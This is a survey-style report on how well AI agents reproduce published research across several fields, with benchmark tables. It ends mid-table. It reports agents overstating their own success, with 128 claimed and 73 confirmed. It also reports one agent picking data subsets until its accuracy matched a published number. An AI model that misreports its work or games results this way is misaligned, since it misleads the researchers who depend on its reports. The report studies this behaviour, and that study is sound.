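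Unsuccessful runs used only 29% of their allowed computing time on average, so a lack of time does not explain most of the failures. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper. Successful agents that had to rebuild a component usually checked it before starting a long computation. In another 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell how many of these misses were the agent's fault, because no human had tried the same reproductions on the same machines.

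The agents' own reports were unreliable. They claimed 128 successes, but an LLM judge that examined the logs and outputs confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19 and had 27 confirmed. The judge also made mistakes, but its verdicts mostly agreed with those of human graders. In a hackathon on 2,226 papers from another conference, agents run by independent teams produced conflicting results on 242, according to Abid in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*.

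### Could the agents have remembered the results?

Many published papers are in the training data of language models, so an agent might recall a result instead of computing it. A common test compares an agent's scores on papers published before and after the model's training cutoff. On SocSci-Repro-Bench, Claude Code scored 93.3% on the earlier papers and 96.2% on the later ones, while Codex scored 62.9% and 62.5%. If memory were the main explanation for these scores, both agents should have done worse on the later papers.

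Alizadeh and colleagues assume that the training data ended in April 2025 for Claude Code and May 2024 for Codex, but Kohler and colleagues give August 2025 for both. If August is correct, the models may have seen some of the papers treated as new. Kohler and colleagues compared papers from before and after the August date and found no significant difference, but they had only five papers in each group.

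Alizadeh and colleagues also asked the agents to identify each study from its anonymous files. Claude Code got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for 11.1% of the papers, and Codex did so for none. The agents therefore probably did not recognise most of the studies, though a model could reproduce a number from its training data without being able to name the source.

Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. On the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench, both agents scored 100% when they could see the titles and authors' names. When the researchers removed this information, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% of tasks and Codex's to 76.5%. The researchers concluded that the agents had previously retrieved or inferred some answers. But the share of tasks on which Codex could not get the code to work also rose, from 0% to 16.7%. That rise would be evidence of retrieval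 if Codex had skipped running some of the code when it knew which paper it had, but not if removing the names had made some of the code harder to run.

Memory probably doesn't explain most of the success on SocSci-Repro-Bench or in the study by Kohler and colleagues. Memory is harder to rule out for RECLAIM, because its models came out after the papers and may have trained on the papers' code.

### When the original analysis is wrong

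A successful reproduction shows that the data and method lead to the published result, but the method may still be wrong. Suppose a survey study accidentally left out everyone over 65. An agent that runs the study's code will leave out the same people, get the published number and receive full marks. SocSci-Repro-Bench's screening would not have caught a mistake like this, because the code gives the published result every time.

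Re-implementation is more likely to expose the mistake. If the paper describes a sample of all adults, the agent's new code will include the older people and give a different result. But the agent would fail if it were graded against the published number. And if the paper describes an unsuitable statistical model, the agent will use that model and may reproduce the wrong conclusion exactly.

REPRO-Bench, released in 2025, comes closer to testing whether agents notice such problems. The agent receives a social science paper with its code, data and main findings, and scores its reproducibility from 1 to 4. A 1 means the main findings do not reproduce, and a 2 means the code has minor errors that leave the main findings intact. A 3 means the presentation differs slightly, for example in rounding, and a 4 means the main findings reproduce fully.

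The best agent in the original study gave the correct score to 36.6% of the 112 papers. In *PaperRepro*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) raised this to 44.6% by using separate agents to install software, run the code and compare the results. After they corrected problems with 13 of the benchmark's entries, their system scored 50.9%. This is only slightly better than the 45.5% that a program would score by doing no analysis and always answering 4, which is the correct score for 51 of the 112 papers in the corrected version.

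The system was especially weak at finding errors in code. On the original benchmark, it gave the correct score to only 14% of the papers whose true score was 2, and gave many of the rest a 1 or a 4. It also missed some severe mismatches between paper and code when the code ran successfully. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an old model, so current agents may do better.

ReplicatorBench tests replication by having agents extract a claim from a paper, look for new data and interpret the result. Alizadeh and colleagues report that models extracted information reasonably well but were much worse at reasoning about evidence and methods. The benchmark has only 19 studies, because few replications have the detailed expert records needed to grade an agent.

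## How well do agents carry out bioinformatics pipelines?

Agents now correctly answer most short bioinformatics questions that have one clear answer. When they have to take a whole study from raw data to results, the best agents reproduce about half of the published files closely enough to pass. Much of this work starts with RNA sequencing.

### An RNA-sequencing pipeline, step by step

The biologist with the twelve mice started from a finished table of counts, which takes several steps to produce. The lab first extracts RNA from each mouse's tissue and converts it into short fragments of DNA. A sequencing machine then reads the letters of each fragment, often 150 from each end, and saves tens of millions of these *reads* for each mouse. Every letter has a quality score, Q = −10 log₁₀ P, where P is the estimated probability that the letter is wrong, so a score of 30 means an estimated 1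 in 1,000 chance of error.

*Quality control* comes next. A program such as FastQC summarises the scores and reports any leftover adapters, the artificial sequences the lab attached to the fragments. Another program trims off the adapters and the unreliable ends of reads. The scientist or agent also has to decide whether to keep a poor sample in the study.

*Alignment* locates each read in a reference mouse genome, and a counting program adds up the reads that fall inside each gene. A faster alternative, *quantification*, matches the reads to a list of known RNA molecules and estimates how many came from each. For both, the settings must match the lab's methods. For example, some lab kits preserve which of the two DNA strands a read came from. If an agent sets the counting program to the wrong strand, the program ignores most of the reads but still writes a table that includes every gene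 and mouse.

This table is the *count matrix*, and *differential expression* analysis uses it to find the genes whose activity differs between the groups. Comparing the raw counts would be misleading. If one mouse yielded a third as many reads as the others, a gene that is equally active in all of them might have 30 reads in that mouse and 90 in the rest. DESeq2, a widely used package, therefore estimates a size factor sⱼ for each mouse j. It treats the count for gene i as a random number with

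mean μᵢⱼ = sⱼqᵢⱼ and variance μᵢⱼ + αᵢμᵢⱼ²,

where qᵢⱼ is the gene's activity and αᵢ reflects how much that activity varies among similar mice. The package then tests whether q differs between treated and untreated animals. It needs raw counts because it does the scaling itself.

Finally, *pathway enrichment* looks for groups of related genes that occur unusually often among the results. Suppose 212 of the 14,000 tested genes passed the threshold, and a known pathway includes 100 of the tested genes. About 1.5 of the pathway's genes (100 × 212 / 14,000) would be among the 212 by chance. If nine are, the pathway is worth investigating. An agent that used all 20,000 genes in the original table as the background would calculate an expected count of only 1.1 and so overstate the enrichment. Another method, gene set enrichment analysis, ranks all the genes instead of applying a threshold.

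Workflow managers can already run such chains of programs reliably. Bandara, Liang and colleagues (2026) write in *BaseCamp* that in DNA sequencing, people still make most of the decisions around the programs, such as which quality threshold suits a sample and which borderline results need an expert. An agent that runs a pipeline on its own has to make these decisions too.

### Short questions with one answer

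The first version of BixBench, released in March 2025, had 296 questions about 53 analyses supplied by bioinformatics experts. Rodriques and colleagues had a language model draft the questions, and analysts approved, edited or rejected them. Although the agents had all the necessary software installed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 17% of the open-ended questions right and GPT-4o got 9%.

Offering multiple-choice answers barely helped. Both models scored slightly above chance, about as well as they did without analysing the data. When they could also answer "insufficient information", they chose it so often that they scored below chance.

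By February 2026, four newer agents had scored between 38.5% and 52.2% on the full benchmark, according to Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026). Phylo makes one of the four, Biomni Lab. It found that some errors, such as mixing genes that had become more active with genes that had become less active, reflected gaps in the agents' knowledge of biology. But it blamed other failures on vague questions or wrong reference answers, including one from an analysis that had run DESeq2 on data that were already normalised. Phylo and several experts therefore put together BixBench-Verified-50, a set of 50 questions, some with clearer wording or corrected answers.

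| Agent | Full BixBench | BixBench-Verified-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% |

Phylo ran the same agents on both sets, so the gains of 23 to 37 percentage points come from the questions. Clearer questions probably explain much of the gain, but the 50 questions Phylo kept may also be easier than the ones it left out. Phylo revised the questions after studying the agents' failures, so Biomni Lab's lead on this set is weak evidence that it is the better product.

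Other companies soon reported similar scores for their own agents. Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* reports 92.0% for Axon, and K-Dense reports 90% for K-Dense Web, which took about two minutes per question. Axon's score comes from a majority vote over five runs on multiple-choice questions with no option to decline. Without the vote, Axon scored 89.2%.

The highest score comes from general models with access to *skills*, written instructions for particular kinds of scientific work. In *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*, GPT-5.5 with web access answered 49 of the 50 questions correctly. Its only error was over whether a more essential gene should have a higher or a more negative score. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, both without web access, scored 88% and 84%. Many of their errors occurred when they lacked an outside resource, such as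 a database of pathways.

Mirror Physics considers BixBench-Verified-50 saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best agents. Liu, Ho and colleagues describe the original BixBench as "mostly saturated" in *LifeSciBench*. The scores support the first claim, since each question in the revised set is worth two percentage points and the leading systems are only a few questions apart. Phylo's best result on the full set was 52.2%, which doesn't support the second claim, although some reference answers in that set are wrong, so even a perfect agent would score below 100%.

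CompBioBench avoids much of this ambiguity by building the answer into the data. In *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology* (Nair, Gunsalus and colleagues, 2026), the researchers made 100 tasks from synthetic data, altered data and real datasets whose descriptions they had removed or scrambled. For example, a designer can swap the labels of two samples and ask which two were swapped, a question with only one correct answer.

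The agents were general-purpose coding tools that started with almost no software installed and had to find what they needed. Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 83% and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82%. Claude Code scored 81% with Opus 4.6 and 78% with Opus 4.7. On the hardest questions, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 69%, and Gemini CLI dropped to 49%.

Nair and colleagues conclude that agents are adept at problems of this kind. This is a substantial result because the tasks require several steps and custom code. But someone had already narrowed each problem to a question with one checkable answer, and that narrowing is often the hard part of working with new data.

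### Whole studies

BixBench3, released in August 2026, requires much more work per task. In each of its 20 tasks, the agent must re-implement a whole study using prescribed methods and produce between 4 and 14 artifacts. There are 138 artifacts across all the tasks. A task's score is the share of its artifacts that match the published files closely enough to pass.

Sixteen tasks involve gene activity, and six involve *epigenomics*, the study of chemical marks on DNA and of how cells package it. Each task has between 7 and 241 GB of raw data. Koch and colleagues ran each of 13 models once on every task. The average attempt took 6.8 hours, cost $43 and processed 102 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The most expensive cost $525.

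GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score at release, 0.48. Gemini 4 Argon led the leaderboard with 0.523 as of 30 November 2026. The table shows a selection of models.

| Model | Average score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.523 | $59.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.502 | $42.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.492 | $44.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 | $33.88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.470 | $13.46 |
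| Kimi K3 | 0.470 | $15.34 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.369 | $1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.248 | $129.14 |

The top models' scores differ little. A typical task has five artifacts, so passing one more raises the task's score by 0.2 and the average over 20 tasks by 0.01. Gemini 4 Argon's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore equivalent to passing about two more artifacts. Costs differ much more. On Koch and colleagues' leaderboard, GPT-6 Luna gets about 70% of the top score for 2% of the price.

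Strict grading also affects the ranking. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.41, largely because it broke the rules for output files on three tasks. On one, it renamed columns, and the grading program treated them as missing. Without those three tasks, it would have nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol. A scientist would probably have spotted the renamed columns within a minute, but a later step in an automated pipeline might also have failed to find them.

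Agents did much worse on the largest datasets. The average score was 0.37 for tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data, 0.34 for those with 50 to 100 GB, and 0.10 for those above 100 GB. Koch and colleagues suggest that large datasets leave more time for early errors to build up. The limits of 24 hours and 500 GB of writable storage may also have contributed. Koch and colleagues judged every study feasible within these limits, but an agent that wastes a few hours on a large dataset has less chance to recover.

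It is less clear that performance falls further along a pipeline. Agents scored 0.30 on artifacts one step from the raw data, 0.44 on those two steps away and 0.24 on those three or more steps away, so late artifacts are the hardest but the decline is not steady. The paper's abstract combines the first two steps and compares their score of 0.36 with 0.24 for later ones. The announcement by Koch and colleagues says that performance "generally declined" along the pipeline, and compares 0.30 for the first step with 0.24 for the third and beyond.

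Second-step files pass more often than the first-step files they depend on, possibly because some errors that make a first-step file fail do little harm later. For example, a count matrix with every value doubled would fail, but the ratio between treated and untreated animals would be unchanged, so the list of affected genes could still pass. The two steps are also hard to compare directly because their files come from different mixes of tasks.

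According to the LLM judge's failure labels, stopping early was twice as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs as in all runs, and repeating a failed command without changing the approach was 2.2 times as common. Of the 65 runs in the top quarter, one stopped early and none got stuck repeating a failed command. Wrong settings were less common in the worst runs than in the others, probably because a run has to get fairly far before it can set up a method wrongly. Better agents may therefore fail less visibly, since a run with a wrong setting can still produce a complete set of files, unlike one that stops early.

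### Which steps are hardest?

When an agent fails a step in BixBench3, the result doesn't always show whether the step was hard or an earlier error caused the failure. The company LatchBio has built benchmarks that test individual steps. Several use data from *single-cell* sequencing, which counts the RNA in each of thousands of cells instead of in a whole tissue sample. Scientists then group similar cells (*clustering*) and identify the type of cell in each group, such as a kind of immune cell (*cell typing*).

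In *scBench*, Workman, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 394 problems. In each problem, the agent receives real data prepared up to a certain step and has to do only that step. The researchers ran several valid methods on the data and used the results to set the range of accepted answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 52.8%.

| Step | Average of eight models | Best model |
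|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 70.4% | 83.8% |
| Quality control | 55.3% | 63.9% |
| Clustering | 38.3% | 52.7% |
| Cell typing | 34.9% | 48.2% |
| Differential expression | 27.0% | 41.4% |

Differential expression was the hardest step even though the agents started from correctly prepared data, so errors from earlier steps can't explain the low score. It was probably hardest because it involves so many decisions. An agent normalising data often needs only to find the right function, but for differential expression it has to choose which cells to compare and which test to use. In BixBench3, where the instructions specify these choices, second-step files such as differential expression tables had the highest pass rate. The two benchmarks use different data and grading, but together they suggest that agents are better at carrying out an analysis plan than at making one.

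Average scores also depended on the platform that produced the data, ranging from 59.1% for CSGenetics to 26.4% for MissionBio. Workman and colleagues think MissionBio is rarer in the models' training data. The MissionBio tasks are also a different kind of test, because the platform measures DNA and proteins rather than RNA.

Agents can make errors by applying a common single-cell filter to *spatial* data, which also record where in the tissue the RNA was. In single-cell work, analysts often discard cells with fewer than about 200 detected genes, since these may be damaged or empty. Some spatial methods detect so few genes per cell that a sensible minimum is between 5 and 20. In *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 typically used a minimum of 10, but the other six models typically used 100 or 200. Setting the minimum that high doesn't trigger an error, but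 it can discard many good cells.

Newer models have improved unevenly on these benchmarks. LatchBio's *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?* (August 2026) reports scBench scores of 62.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.1% for Claude Opus 5. Some of the rise since Opus 4.6 may come from changes to the test, because LatchBio had revised its problems after further review by scientists (*scBench Updates*). LatchBio's *New Frontier Models Are Faster, Not More Reliable, at Spatial Biology* reports that GPT-5.5 took nearly half as long as GPT-5.4 on SpatialBench but scored almost the same, 57.6% against 57.4%. In *EpiBench* (Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues, 2026), which has 106 epigenomics problems, the best system passed 45.0% of its attempts.

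Scores are lower still when agents receive raw or nearly raw data and must reach a study's conclusion without a prescribed method. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology*, the best systems passed 16 of 63 runs, or 25.4%. On a similar set of spatial tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 38.9% and Claude Opus 5 reached 25.0%. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes another benchmark that leaves the method to the agent.

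Some failures on long tasks are unrelated to biology. Claude Opus 5 often started a long computation in the background and checked on it repeatedly. In all three of its runs that hit a six-hour limit, it was waiting for a background job that never signalled completion.

### General and specialised agents

According to *A Research Agent for All Biology*, Biomni, a 2025 biology research agent and the forerunner of Biomni Lab, writes a plan and then carries it out in code. A second copy of the model checks each intermediate output and sends the agent back if it skipped a step or made something up. Biomni scored 17.3% on a set of very hard biomedical questions. Its underlying model scored 6% alone and 12.2% with access to research literature.

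Other specialised agents have a narrower purpose. AutoBA plans and runs bioinformatics analyses, while CellAgent and CellVoyager work on single-cell data. Phylo's comparison included none of the three, so it doesn't show how they would perform against current coding agents.

The best evidence for specialisation comes from SpatialBench, where Workman and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in three harnesses. It scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in LatchBio's own agent. The model was the same each time, so the gains must come from the harness. LatchBio's agent helped most with quality control, raising the score from 21.7% to 55.8%, but Claude Code did better on questions about spatial patterns, scoring 66.7% against 57.4%. LatchBio also designed the benchmark, so its agent may suit these problems unusually well.

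General agents may now need less help from the harness. LatchBio compared 508 pairs of runs in which Claude Opus 5 worked on the same problem in Claude Code and in Pi, another general coding harness. Both runs passed or both failed in 87% of pairs, and each harness passed in about half of the rest. Pi cost about a quarter as much as Claude Code.

Claude Code spent more effort checking its work, with mixed results. On one problem, it tested whether its cell groups were stable and correctly found two subtypes, while the Pi run reported four. On another, both runs correctly calculated that a gene was about 19% specific to a cell type, but the Claude Code run then decided that contamination had distorted the figure and reported 85%.

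GPT-5.5 reached 98% on BixBench-Verified-50, which also suggests that a general agent can pick up much of the specialist knowledge it needs from written instructions and the web. But none of these studies ran the same recent model in both a general and a specialised harness, and the SpatialBench comparison used a model from 2025, so it is uncertain whether specialised agents still have an advantage.

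BaseCamp instead uses specialisation to limit what the language model does. Established programs perform every calculation on the DNA sequences, while six agents choose the programs and settings, interpret the output and decide what to do next. Bandara and colleagues report that the agents' settings agreed with expert practice. The system also records everything its filters remove, so if the agents chose a bad threshold, a scientist could look up which results it had removed.

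## Can agents set up and run physical simulations?

Agents can get many simulations to run, but the results are often wrong or impossible to check. In a demanding recent test of fluid dynamics, the best system completed 72 of 100 tasks but passed every check on only 6. Tests in molecular dynamics and on published physics papers show a similar gap. None of these tests used the models that now lead BixBench3, so current agents may do better.

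### What a simulation needs

Unlike a data analysis, which starts from measurements, a simulation calculates its data from the equations of physics. To estimate the drag on a chimney in a light wind, for example, an engineer describes the *geometry*, meaning the chimney and a large box of air around it. She then divides the air into a *mesh* of small cells, because the program calculates one speed and one pressure per cell.

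*Boundary conditions* specify what happens at the edges of the box and on the chimney. Here, air enters on one side at 2 m/s, leaves on the other, and stands still where it touches the brick. *Initial conditions* specify the speed and pressure of the air at the start. The engineer also has to choose a *physical model*. Simulating every small eddy behind the chimney would take too long, so she picks equations that approximate the eddies' average effect.

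She still has to choose the *time step*, which is the interval between one calculated state and the next. She also has to choose the *solver settings*, which include the method for approximating the equations and how small the remaining error must be before the program stops. Finally, she has to show that the drag would barely change if the cells were smaller.

In OpenFOAM, a free program for fluid dynamics, these choices go into a set of text files, which a language model can write. The files have to agree with one another. OpenFOAM stops with an error if the mesh file calls a surface "chimney" and the boundary file calls it "wall", but it still runs if the boundary file sets the wind to 20 m/s instead of the intended 2 m/s.

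### Checking the time step and the mesh

The *Courant number* shows how many cells the flow crosses in one time step:

C = u Δt / Δx,

where u is the speed of the flow, Δt the time step and Δx the width of a cell. If the wind blows at 2 m/s, the time step is 0.01 s and the cells are 0.01 m wide, C = 2 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 2.

That is too high for common *explicit* schemes, which calculate each cell's new value from the old values in that cell and its neighbours. Information can travel only one cell per step, but the air travels two. Small errors grow with every step until the results are meaningless, and the run usually crashes. To prevent this, C must be at most 1, so the engineer needs a time step of 0.005 s or less. *Implicit* schemes can stay stable at higher values, but they may blur rapid changes in the flow.

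A mesh that is too coarse gives no such warning. To detect it, the engineer repeats the simulation with cells half as wide, then halves them again. Suppose the drag coefficient, a standard measure of drag, is 1.20 on the coarse mesh, 1.08 on the medium one and 1.05 on the fine one. The changes are 0.12 and 0.03, so the second is a quarter of the first. The *observed order* of convergence is

p = ln(0.12 / 0.03) / ln 2 = 2,

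which means that halving the cells divides the error by 2² = 4. She can use this to estimate the result on an infinitely fine mesh:

1.05 − 0.03 / (2² − 1) = 1.04.

The drag computed on the fine mesh is therefore within about 1% of the limit. If the solver's method is second-order in theory, the agreement with that order shows that the program has solved the chosen equations accurately. With an unsuitable turbulence model, however, the drag could converge just as well to the wrong value.

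The test also takes a lot of computation. Halving the cell width in three dimensions creates eight times as many cells, and keeping the same Courant number requires twice as many time steps, so each refinement takes about 16 times as much computation. An agent with a time limit may not be able to finish it.

### Fluid dynamics

In *EasyFoam*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) graded OpenFOAM agents on whether the whole workflow finished, whether the solution was numerically sound (for example, stable and within physical bounds), and whether the requested quantities, such as drag, met the task's requirements. To meet them, a quantity often had to fall within a set tolerance of a reference value.

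Their benchmark, ExtFoamBench, has 100 tasks in ten families, including flow around a car, rising bubbles and stirred reactors. One task has the agent run the same problem at three resolutions and compare the results. The researchers ran a reference case for every task and hid it from the agents. They also applied the three checks to FoamBench, an older set of 126 tasks from *CFDLLMBench* (2025). Most of those tasks vary the settings of OpenFOAM tutorials. All four systems used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

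| System | FoamBench: ran | FoamBench: passed all three checks | ExtFoamBench: ran | ExtFoamBench: passed all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyFoam | 97.6% | 41.3% | 72% | 6% |
| Foam-Agent | 59.5% | 4.0% | 27% | 0% |
| ChatCFD | 34.9% | 16.7% | 13% | 0% |
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 28.6% | 4.8% | 8% | 0% |

Foam-Agent completed more FoamBench tasks than ChatCFD but got far fewer right, so ranking the systems by completed runs would have been misleading. EasyFoam came out ahead, but the researchers who tested it also built it, so its lead needs independent confirmation. Their finding that systems complete more runs than they get right is more convincing, because the gap is just as large for EasyFoam.

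On ExtFoamBench, 62 of EasyFoam's solutions were numerically sound, but 56 of these failed the check on the requested quantities. In 51 of the 56, the agent had extracted those quantities, but at least one did not match the reference. The reference is a simulation, so an agent that made a different but defensible choice might also fail. However, the other three systems still scored zero when the researchers doubled the tolerances.

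One FoamBench task shows how a run can end normally without doing what the user asked. The instructions specified 500 iterations, but the solver stopped after 145 because the case had inherited a stopping rule from a tutorial. A version of EasyFoam without its repair step detected the conflict but left the case unchanged. The full version removed the rule, reran the solver and passed.

A correct simulation is of limited use if nobody can trace the reported number to it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, using 30 OpenFOAM tasks about wind in cities. An agent could earn 60 points for complete, readable files and a record of its runs, and another 40 for its numerical work. On most tasks, a separate program recalculated the numerical results from the raw output and compared them with a reference. A basic agent scored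 at least 60 on 28 tasks but earned credit for its numerical work on only 6.

In another task, the agent simulated all three required cases but left the raw wind speeds for the first case out of its list of evidence. The grading program could not recalculate the result, so it gave no credit for it. Missing credit on this benchmark therefore does not always mean that the physics was wrong.

Qu and colleagues then ran the same model in WindPilot, a harness that checks the files during the run and has a language model review them before submission. The number of tasks with numerical credit rose to 17. In the three-case task, the review found that the heat flow at the ground did not match the instructions. The agent corrected it and reran all three cases. This time it earned 25 of the 40 points, all for evidence and calculations that the grading program could repeat. It apparently earned none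 for agreement with the reference, so the new result may still have been physically wrong.

These findings make older success rates hard to interpret. Qu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which Foam-Agent successfully executed 88.2% of the basic FoamBench cases. That figure measures whether runs completed, and the result from Yin and colleagues suggests that many completed runs would fail a check of the physics. In *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026), for example, the model MiniMax-M2.1 often failed to build an adequate mesh even when the simulation could run, while GPT-5.2 more often captured the shape of the obstacle correctly.

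### Molecular dynamics

Molecular dynamics simulates the motion of individual atoms. The scientist chooses a *force field*, a set of formulas for how the atoms attract and repel one another, and the program moves every atom in time steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ s). A typical run first removes overlaps between atoms, then brings the system to the right temperature and pressure, and finally starts the *production* stage, which supplies the data.

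Kumar, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *MDGYM*, tested agents on 169 problems in two common programs, LAMMPS and GROMACS. Easy problems require finding quantities such as temperature, while hard ones involve quantities such as viscosity that need a special simulation or further calculation. Experts ran each simulation to get reference values, and a program accepted answers within 5% of them. The researchers also checked by hand for guessed answers.

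| Share of problems | Easy: Claude Code | Easy: Codex | Hard: Claude Code | Hard: Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tried to run a simulation | 84% | 98% | 68% | 60% |
| It reported an answer | 33% | 37% | 25% | 24% |
| The answer was correct | 21% | 21% | 4% | 4% |

Claude Code used Sonnet 4.6 and Codex used GPT-5.2-Codex. The top row includes simulations that crashed, so it overstates how many ran successfully. Across all 169 problems, only 58 of Claude Code's runs and 49 of Codex's completed the production stage.

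Time pressure probably explains some of the failures. Each agent had five minutes plus three times the running time of the reference simulation, so for a ten-minute simulation it had 35 minutes to write the files, run them and fix any errors. In a separate check, five human experts got 87 of 95 quantities right, which shows that most of the reference values are reproducible but that an expert can miss the 5% tolerance. This result is not directly comparable with the agents' scores, because an agent had to get every quantity in a problem right.

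An agent can also run a sound simulation but analyse its output badly. To find the temperature at which a material turns glassy, for example, an analyst plots density against temperature, fits one straight line to the high-temperature data and another to the low-temperature data, and takes the temperature where they cross. Choosing different temperature ranges for the two lines can give a noticeably different answer from the same simulation.

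Other studies of molecular dynamics agents use weaker tests of the physics. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), a language model checked the agent's LAMMPS scripts against a list of rules. The pass rate for a thermal conductivity task rose from 42% to 95% when the researchers added two helper components, and the rate for depositing copper on a surface rose from zero to 64% with further help from stronger models. These rates measure how often scripts followed the rules, but a script that follows them can still produce a wrong conductivity.

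*DynaMate* (2025) describes an agent that simulates proteins with drug-like molecules. It counts a run as successful if the right tools ran, the output files were not empty and the simulation stayed stable. A simulation with an unsuitable force field could meet all three conditions. *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) uses a more informative test, comparing the properties of aluminium calculated by an agent with those from an established software toolkit.

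### Density functional theory

Density functional theory (DFT) uses quantum mechanics to calculate the energy and arrangement of electrons in a molecule or crystal. The user chooses a *functional*, which approximates how the electrons affect one another, and usually, for each element, a *pseudopotential*, a file that stands in for the inner electrons. Other settings control the resolution, as the mesh does in fluid dynamics. The program adjusts its estimate of the electron density until the estimate stops changing, and later calculations often start from that density.

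This handover between stages is easy to get wrong. *LatticeMind* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.4-mini wrote input files for VASP, a common DFT program, in a single attempt. The files ran in 7 of 19 cases. In 13 of the cases, a later stage should have reused the density from an earlier one, but the model never set up this handover correctly. The few of these that ran recalculated the density at each stage.

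According to *AutoDFT* (2026), a single VASP setting, ICHARG, controls this by determining whether the program creates, reads or reuses a density. The full LatticeMind system, which prescribes the stages and checks the files before running them, set up the handover in all 13 chains. But GPT-5.4-mini could not see error messages or try again in this test, so its result is weak evidence of what it could do as an agent.

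*VASP Agent* (2025) measures the two kinds of success separately. An agent completes a workflow if it produces output that a program can read. The second measure is how far the calculated values are from reference values, averaged over completed cases only. An agent that fails on difficult materials could therefore look more accurate than one that finishes them with moderate errors, unless readers consider both measures.

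In *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026), a small model uses density functional theory (DFT) to audit published results. The model can propose finer settings, but ordinary code determines whether the calculation has converged and rejects any change that would reduce the amount of computation. A second agent, the Critic, can then check details such as the units, the crystal's symmetry and the methods reported in the paper. If the calculation has not converged or the crystal has lost its expected symmetry, the Critic marks the case as inconclusive and withholds the comparison with the paper. This prevents an agent from blaming the paper for a discrepancy caused by its own unfinished calculation.

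### Claims from materials science

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on AUTOMAT, a benchmark of 85 claims from 10 papers. The claims involve DFT, molecular dynamics, machine learning and simulations of defects in metals. Each agent received a claim, the paper and any supporting files, and had up to 72 hours to produce evidence for or against the claim. The benchmark also includes a step-by-step solution for every claim, hidden from the agents and based on information from the papers' authors.

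An LLM judge compared each attempt with this solution and gave it a score from 1 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The agent used the exact method and its results are within the reported tolerance |
| 4 | There are one or two minor faults, and the results are within about twice the tolerance |
| 3 | The method is roughly right, but the results are outside the tolerance |
| 2 | Critical settings are wrong or large parts of the claim are missing |
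| 1 | The agent made no meaningful progress |

A score of 4 or 5 counted as success. Of the five agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, at 53% of claims, and Codex with GPT-5.4 had the lowest, at 23%. When agents had to rebuild the method mainly from the paper, all except Claude Code with Opus had success rates near zero. When they had the necessary code, data or trained models, success rates ranged from 37% to 71%.

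In a separate test where Opus 4.6 could read the files but not run anything, it identified the expected result for 73 of the 85 claims, so understanding the claims was not the main difficulty. For 28 claims, it understood the goal well but specified the method and settings poorly.

Small obstacles caused two failures on DFT claims. In one, the agent needed pseudopotentials for bromine, caesium and lead. The bromine file was version 1.4, so the agent assumed the other two were as well, and gave up when it couldn't find them. The correct files were version 1. In the other, the agent noticed that the supplied files described a crystal with a missing atom, while the claim was about a crystal with an extra one. It stopped after less than nine minutes without building the structure it needed.

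Some tasks supplied finished simulation output and asked the agent only to analyse it and decide whether it supported the claim. Success rates were still only 36% to 45%. The agent has to select the right part of the output and process it the way the claim assumes, and papers often leave out these details. In molecular dynamics, for example, the number of crystal grains counted in a simulated metal can depend on the thresholds set in the analysis software.

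An agent can reproduce a published number without testing the claim behind it, as happened with one claim about a machine-learning model. The paper reported an accuracy of about 0.89 for alloys at temperatures between 1250 and 1450. The agent did not know which of the 35 input columns held the temperature. It picked the wrong one, tried several ranges and kept the combination whose accuracy, 0.8894, was closest to the published figure. This showed only that some subset of the data gives an accuracy near 0.89. The attempt still received a 4 and counted as a success.

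To test the judge, Huang and colleagues had experts score 40 attempts without seeing its scores. The experts' scores matched the judge's in 77.5% of cases. The experts counted as successes all 13 attempts that the judge did, plus two more, so the judge may be slightly too strict. The experts were more willing than the judge to give credit for a scientifically reasonable partial reproduction.

### Physics papers without the code

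In *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives the text of a published paper but none of its code. It has to implement the method from scratch, run it and save the results as tables of numbers. The 30 tasks cover fields such as plasma physics, quantum optics and nuclear physics. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced each paper's results, and a grading agent compared the new code and numbers with theirs. The table shows average scores over three runs per task.

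| What the grader scored | Weight | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the method | 5% | 78% | 72% |
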